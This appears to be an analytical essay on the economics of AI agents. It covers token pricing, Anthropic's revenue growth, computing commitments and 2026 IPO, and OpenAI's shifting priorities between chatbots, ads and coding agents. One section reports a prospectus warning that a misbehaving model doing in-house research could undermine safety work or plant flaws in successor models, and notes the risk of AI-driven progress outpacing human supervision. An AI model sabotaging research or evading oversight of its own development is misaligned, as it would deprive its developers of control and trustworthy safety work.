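The table compares a hypothetical agent, which starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, with a chat that starts from nothing and adds 500 tokens with each question and answer. Both are priced at $0.68 per million tokens, the average that Ramp's customers paid in September 2026.

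| Job | Steps | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with ten questions | 10 | 27,500 | 2 cents |
| Agent, short job | 50 | 3.55 million | $2.41 |
| Agent, longer job | 100 | 12.1 million | $8.23 |

The short job costs about 130 times as much as the chat. Doubling its length more than triples the bill, because the second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. The token counts are invented for illustration, and real bills are lower when the developer discounts text the model has already read. Still, a seller who charges by the token has a reason to prefer customers who use agents, and to want those agents to work longer.

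Customers' spending fits this arithmetic. In the third quarter of 2026, business users of Claude who didn't use it for coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. The top 5% of business users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (华尔街见闻 [Wallstreetcn], 2026). The article's summary overstates this by applying the figure to everyone who uses Claude Code. At $8.23 a job, $1,500 would pay for about nine long jobs every working day, which is believable for a programmer who keeps several agents running.

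Anthropic also earns most of its money by charging per token. Usage charges brought in $13.1 billion, or 80% of its revenue, in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Those subscriptions include business plans, so individuals paying a monthly fee supplied less than a fifth of revenue.

### The revenue record

Anthropic has occasionally published annualized figures, usually when raising money. The table combines those collected by Futurum Group with two for Claude Code alone, the first from the investment site Inter Capital and the second from Anthropic's (2026) funding announcement.

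| Date | Anthropic, annualized | Claude Code, annualized |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | – |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | – |
| November 2025 | – | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | – |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | over $2.5 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | – |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | – |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | – |

These figures agree with other published figures. Fortune (2026) also gives $47 billion for May. In February, Anthropic said Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year. It must therefore have been below about $1.25 billion in January, which is close to Inter Capital's figure for November.

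Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's annualized figure is higher than its actual revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 at an annualized rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to Parekh.

Anthropic's actual revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026). 华尔街见闻 gives the same figures. Revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

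It is unclear whether Claude Code caused most of this growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $5 billion between the end of 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code's annualized revenue more than doubled in that time to over $2.5 billion, so it accounted for at least $1.25 billion, or a quarter, of the increase. Anthropic hasn't published a later figure, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) still used $2.5 billion in the second quarter.

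Claude Code can be called the main source of growth only if that includes coding done with Claude through other companies' products. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributed the growth to business demand for Claude's coding abilities, whether customers bought them through Claude Code or another product. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) give Claude Code itself more credit, saying it "took the software development world by storm". They work at SemiAnalysis, which sells estimates of AI companies' finances, and they published the piece in July, before the prospectus was public.

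Customers who were already paying a year earlier now paid about nine times as much, according to 华尔街见闻, which reports a net revenue retention of about 900%. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in twelve months grew from over 950 to over 11,900. Programmers were evidently using what their employers bought. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited an analysis that attributed 4% of all public code changes on GitHub to Claude Code, double the share a month before.

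The best evidence that better models drove the sales is that models no more than six months old supplied over 80% of revenue (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). Customers moved to each new model almost as soon as it came out. If they had mainly been buying a brand or a convenient program, more of them should have stayed with the older, cheaper models. The dates also fit, since Claude Code passed $1 billion in the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and more than doubled over the next three months.

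### Bills that run for years

To serve these customers, Anthropic signed long contracts for computing power. Parekh counts about $800 billion of commitments in the prospectus, including $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips and $115 billion with Google's cloud business. Fried cites a lower total of $637 billion from the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Tunguz may have left out a contract with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion through 2029 because either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. That could explain most of the difference.

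Even the lower total is nine and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Many of the contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, so it would still owe the money if its growth stopped. Many of its customers have made no such commitment, and its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue.

Anthropic's leases create a different kind of pressure from OpenAI's forecasts. OpenAI could lower its estimate of agent revenue and tell investors that ChatGPT was doing better, but Anthropic can't revise a lease in the same way, and it has no other product on the scale of its coding business to fall back on. PitchBook warned that dependence on coding would narrow Anthropic's revenue if business spending on coding levelled off.

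Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, after a 145% rise the quarter before. Revenue growing 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple in a year, but the slowdown lowered investors' expectations for the share sale.

Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on the models. Customers had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and some businesses objected to how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model. He also mentions claims that usage is weak in summer. If he is right about the models, Anthropic's sales depend on staying technically ahead with each release, as Azhar's figure also suggests, and a few months of inferior models can cost it billions in expected revenue.

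### Selling shares

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Two days before the sale, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range. The company instead sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Together, the proceeds and the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June would cover about a third of the lower estimate of its computing commitments.

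The new shareholders have little formal power over what Anthropic builds, and couldn't force it by vote to build more agents or run fewer safety tests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by its seven founders has 50.1% of the general vote, and an independent trust elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

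If shareholders sold and the share price fell, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, and its employees' shares would be worth less. Anthropic has also promised its suppliers so much money that its managers have a strong reason to increase sales even without pressure from shareholders. I expect those contracts to constrain managers more than the stock market does.

### An agent that helps build its successor

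Claude Code is also valuable to Anthropic apart from its sales, because the company's own engineers use it to develop new models. Claude wrote less than 5% of Anthropic's code before the research preview and 80% by 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since an agent may write ten lines where a careful person would write three. Still, the staff clearly do much of their work through the tool.

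Anthropic says this process could end in "closing the loop", with Claude building and training its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The prospectus, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, warns that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to describe every danger to their business, but if his paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic has told investors that automating its research is a commercial necessity.

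In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that a model that behaved badly inside the company could undermine its research or introduce flaws into later models, because Claude increasingly does that research, including the safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In November the company added that future models might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). Progress might then outpace its safety measures. Anthropic said it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision.

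Commercial pressure could therefore conflict with technical readiness more sharply here than it did over Operator. Anthropic would have to choose between supervising the research at a human pace and keeping up with competitors who supervised less. It was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control, but hadn't said when it would make them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

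### Forecasters who expected less

Few people outside the companies had expected this much revenue. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July, and Brookhart and colleagues gave about the same total that month. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

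Anthropic has underestimated its own results at least once. Around the beginning of June, it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, The Next Web reported. Revenue was $11.6 billion, and operating profit was nearly three-quarters higher than expected.

Todd's result weakens the charge that executives talked of enormous revenue only to impress investors, since the sceptics were further from the truth. OpenAI's prediction of $3 billion from agents in 2025 was still far too high, even though total AI revenue later exceeded most expectations. Because so few people foresaw that growth, it is also harder to argue that Anthropic moved into coding agents because it knew they would be lucrative. In 2024 hardly anyone could have shown Cherny's managers a credible forecast of what his program would earn.

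By December 2025 the leadership did expect a prize. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year.

### What revenue changed

In 2025, capability came before commercial pressure. Engineers asked for Claude Code because they wanted to use it in their work. The main commercial decision was whether to release it, and by then Anthropic had months of evidence that it worked.

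In 2026 Anthropic had strong financial reasons to extend what it had learned from Claude Code. An office worker whose access to Claude cost an employer less than $75 a month would bring in much more revenue by using agents all day. In January the company released Claude Cowork, which reads files, operates programs and carries out business tasks for people who don't write code. The prospectus calls such agents "Virtual Collaborators". In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot, so that a user can ask a question and hand over a job in the same conversation.

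Cowork had other causes too. Under the roadmap that Fortune described, Anthropic already planned to expand from technical customers to everyone else. According to the prospectus, people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its launch. Revenue probably had more influence on how soon Anthropic extended agents to office work, and how prominently it featured them, than on whether it did so.

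Anthropic's treatment of free users also reflects where its money comes from. It counts the computing power they use as a sales and marketing expense, part of the $3.8 billion it reported in that category for the first half of the year. 华尔街见闻 argues that when computing power is short, the company favours businesses running agents over individuals chatting. Those businesses spend up to twenty times as much, so any seller might do the same.

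Pressure from customers can also reduce revenue in the short run. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If customers had kept giving Claude the same work, Anthropic would have lost about that share of what they paid. It was betting that they would give Claude more work, at a time when many were complaining about their bills and OpenAI was competing for the same programmers.

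Anthropic's engineers would probably have had their terminal program in November 2024 even without paying customers. But they would have had much less computing power to run it on, and the models that made it worth $2.5 billion a year might have come later.

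## What OpenAI cut and kept when competition tightened

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to delay work on several agents and improve the company's chatbot. By mid-March 2026, managers were telling staff to drop other projects and concentrate on coding agents. OpenAI gave both orders because of competition, mainly from Google in December and from Anthropic in March. A company short of people and computing power has to rank its projects, so the orders show fairly directly what OpenAI's leaders thought they needed. Agents moved from near the bottom of that ranking to near the top between December and March.

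### The code red

Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo after Google released Gemini 3 in November. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, and its lead was larger than these figures suggest because a weekly count misses many people who use an app only once a month. But visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.8 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose 14% to 1.35 billion.

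Press accounts of what Altman delayed differ slightly. The Information, which reported first, named autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Bloomberg's own sources confirmed the memo and its call for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal was more specific, listing advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and the Associated Press (2025) repeated that list. Kahn and colleagues list advertising, e-commerce and, "to a lesser extent", agentic systems.

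Competition therefore set back only some of OpenAI's agents. Those named in these accounts were for consumers, and none of the accounts mentions a delay to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

OpenAI also meant the delay to be short, and planned to end the code red in late January, after eight weeks. That month it announced ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using a person's medical records and fitness data, according to *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* (Rumage, 2026). This may not be the health agent in the memo, since any chatbot can answer questions. Advertising started in February.

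Advertising is the most surprising item on the list. OpenAI was counting on ads to help it break even by 2030, and they could have brought in money from free users quite soon. But a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make Gemini entirely free, which could destroy ChatGPT's subscription business. Users would presumably have been more willing to leave a chatbot that had just added ads. Altman seems to have put keeping users ahead of earning more from them.

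Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the code red helped the company decide what it could "deprioritize". She said GPT-5.2, released in mid-December, had been in development for months and that its timing wasn't directly related to the code red. OpenAI had also declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so the term was less exceptional than it sounded in the headlines.

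### Dropping the "side quests"

In March Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could not let itself be "distracted by side quests". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding what to scale back so that the company could focus on coding and business users. OpenAI declined to comment (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*). Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was acting as if this were another code red (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser*).

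A year earlier, Altman had been proud of OpenAI's many projects and compared them to a series of start-ups inside the company. Current and former employees told the Journal that having so many projects had left the company unfocused, with computing power moving between teams at short notice.

The best-known product OpenAI cut was Sora, an app for making videos with AI, which it said on 24 March it would close. Sora had about a million daily users at its peak in autumn 2025 and soon lost more than half of them. It was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. At $365 million a year, that was about 1.5% of the $25 billion in cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026, so closing Sora did little for the company's finances. The computing power it used mattered more, and before announcing the closure, OpenAI reportedly moved that capacity to a new model, code-named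 Spud, that ran its coding and business products.

When OpenAI moved Sora's chips to other work, Sora's researchers continued simulating the physical world, now for use in robotics, a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

OpenAI also gave up one of its agents, Instant Checkout, which launched in September 2025 and let people buy from Walmart and other shops inside ChatGPT. Rumage explains that handling the transactions proved harder than OpenAI had expected. After six months, the company went back to helping people find products. It also shelved a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversations.

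Codex gained the most. Simo wrote on X that when new bets start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", a company should double down on them. OpenAI decided to combine Codex, ChatGPT and its Atlas browser in one desktop "superapp", with its president, Greg Brockman, temporarily in charge. Heath (2026), who interviewed the team's leaders for *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, reported that Codex was to be the foundation. Codex's product lead, Alexander Embiricos, wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them choose a separate mode, as they had to for ChatGPT Agent.

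This was still partly a gamble. The Decoder estimated that work other than coding probably made up only a few percent of Codex's use when OpenAI announced the superapp. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Heath he expected other office work to change within six months, as programming had.

Simo also told staff that OpenAI would turn its users into "high-compute users" by making ChatGPT a productivity tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*. A subscriber who keeps an agent running all day raises OpenAI's costs but still pays $20 a month. The plan makes financial sense only if such users move to a more expensive subscription or pay by usage, which businesses are more likely to do than consumers.

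OpenAI kept some projects with no obvious connection to coding, including its robotics programme and the hardware device it was developing with former Apple designer Jony Ive. In April, weeks after Simo's speech, it bought a technology talk show.

### Missed goals

OpenAI wanted a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but had 900 million by February 2026. It also missed several monthly sales targets early that year, as Anthropic gained coding and business customers and Gemini gained consumers. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for its future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026).

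When the Journal reported all this in April, OpenAI called the article "prime clickbait" and said the business was "firing on all cylinders". Altman and Friar said in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned". The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* pointed out that none of this contradicted the specific claims about missed targets. OpenAI did have nine million paying business users, four times as many as in September, and businesses supplied over 40% of its revenue. Investors were unconvinced, and shares in SoftBank fell almost 10%.

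OpenAI was worried despite its fast growth because of its computing bill. In November 2025 an investor asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Altman offered to find a buyer for the investor's shares. A few months later, according to Futurism, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

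OpenAI's internal spending forecasts rose despite this apparent cut of more than half. The Information reported that the company expected to spend $665 billion on running and training its AI through 2030, and to burn $111 billion more cash than it had previously predicted. It had also raised its revenue forecast by about 27%, so its expected costs must have risen by even more. Its managers faced growing costs in 2026, whatever investors heard about restraint. The $1.4 trillion was probably a total of plans that OpenAI had never fully budgeted for.

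### A forecast built on advertising

To pay that bill, OpenAI was aiming for about $280 billion in revenue in 2030, more than ten times its annualized revenue in April. It told investors that $100 billion would come from advertising, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028 and $53 billion in 2029.

The previous September, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion from agents in 2030, a quarter of what it now expected from advertising. It may have raised the agent forecast since, but agents were not its only way to promise investors enormous growth. Advertising also suits a chatbot better than an agent, because when an agent does the shopping, nobody sees the advertisements.

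The forecast's obvious weakness is its assumption that OpenAI would have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, three times as many as in February 2026, when it had just missed its goal of one billion. With that many users, $100 billion would be about $36 a year from each. The first trial provided some evidence of demand, reaching $100 million in annualized revenue in under two months.

### From $70 billion to $50 billion

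In late September 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion. The figures differed because OpenAI had given some investors one calculated by Anthropic's method, so that they could compare the two companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI record revenue differently when a customer buys their AI through a cloud provider. If the customer pays $100, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

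OpenAI must keep a much smaller share of its sales through cloud partners than Anthropic does, or leave some of them out. Anthropic pays its partners about 16% of such sales, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. At that rate, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion in partner sales, far more than OpenAI's total.

The lower figure fits OpenAI's other results. According to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), the company told investors that its annualized revenue grew 77% during the third quarter, which puts that revenue at about $28 billion at the end of June.

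| Date | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion |
| April 2026 | about $25 billion |
| End of June 2026 | about $28 billion (calculated) |
| September 2026 | almost $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion |

OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that revenue grew 50% in the third quarter, which would bring it to about $10 billion. If revenue climbed steadily from a yearly rate of $28 billion to one of $50 billion, the third-quarter total would be similar, at just under $10 billion.

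The $70 billion figure is fairer for comparing the rivals, though. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion equals $67 billion a year by its own method. OpenAI was therefore much closer to Anthropic in September than it appears from the corrected figure.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. It stood at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. The Journal's sources partly blamed the new model, GPT-6.2. One early tester wouldn't recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by its computer use, the skill that OpenAI had struggled to sell in 2025.

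OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. That could be true even if the next two months were flat. A source told Forlini that the company now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it expected in the spring, and has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

### Why agents lost in December and won in March

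The table sets out how OpenAI treated its main products under pressure from each rival.

| Product | Code red, December 2025 | Refocusing, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | First priority | Kept, to be combined with Codex |
| Codex | Not among the reported delays | Foundation of the superapp |
| Shopping | Agents delayed | Checkout closed, product search kept |
| Health | Agents delayed | ChatGPT Health kept |
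| Advertising | Delayed | Kept |
| Sora | Not among the reported delays | Closed |

Both times, OpenAI mostly protected whatever was earning money or keeping users. In December that was the chatbot, and OpenAI put off the shopping and health agents it had promised. By March it could see from Claude Code how much a coding agent might earn, and its own coding agent was gaining users. Shopping agents got lower priority both times, even though OpenAI's hundreds of millions of free users gave it a strong financial reason to want them.

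OpenAI may have copied whichever rival was hurting it, with a better chatbot to compete with Gemini and a coding agent to compete with Claude Code. That would explain its choices about ChatGPT and Codex equally well, but not its decision in March to keep ads, since Anthropic had promised in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude would have none.

Technical progress probably contributed as much as competition to the change between December and March. New models had made coding agents more useful in the months before OpenAI moved computing power towards them. Investors had wanted agents since 2024, and OpenAI had promised them billions in agent revenue, but this did not protect the shopping and health agents when ChatGPT was in trouble.

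OpenAI still doesn't rely on agents alone to reassure investors. When the Journal asked about the company's stalled revenue in December 2026, a spokesman pointed to advertising and cybersecurity.
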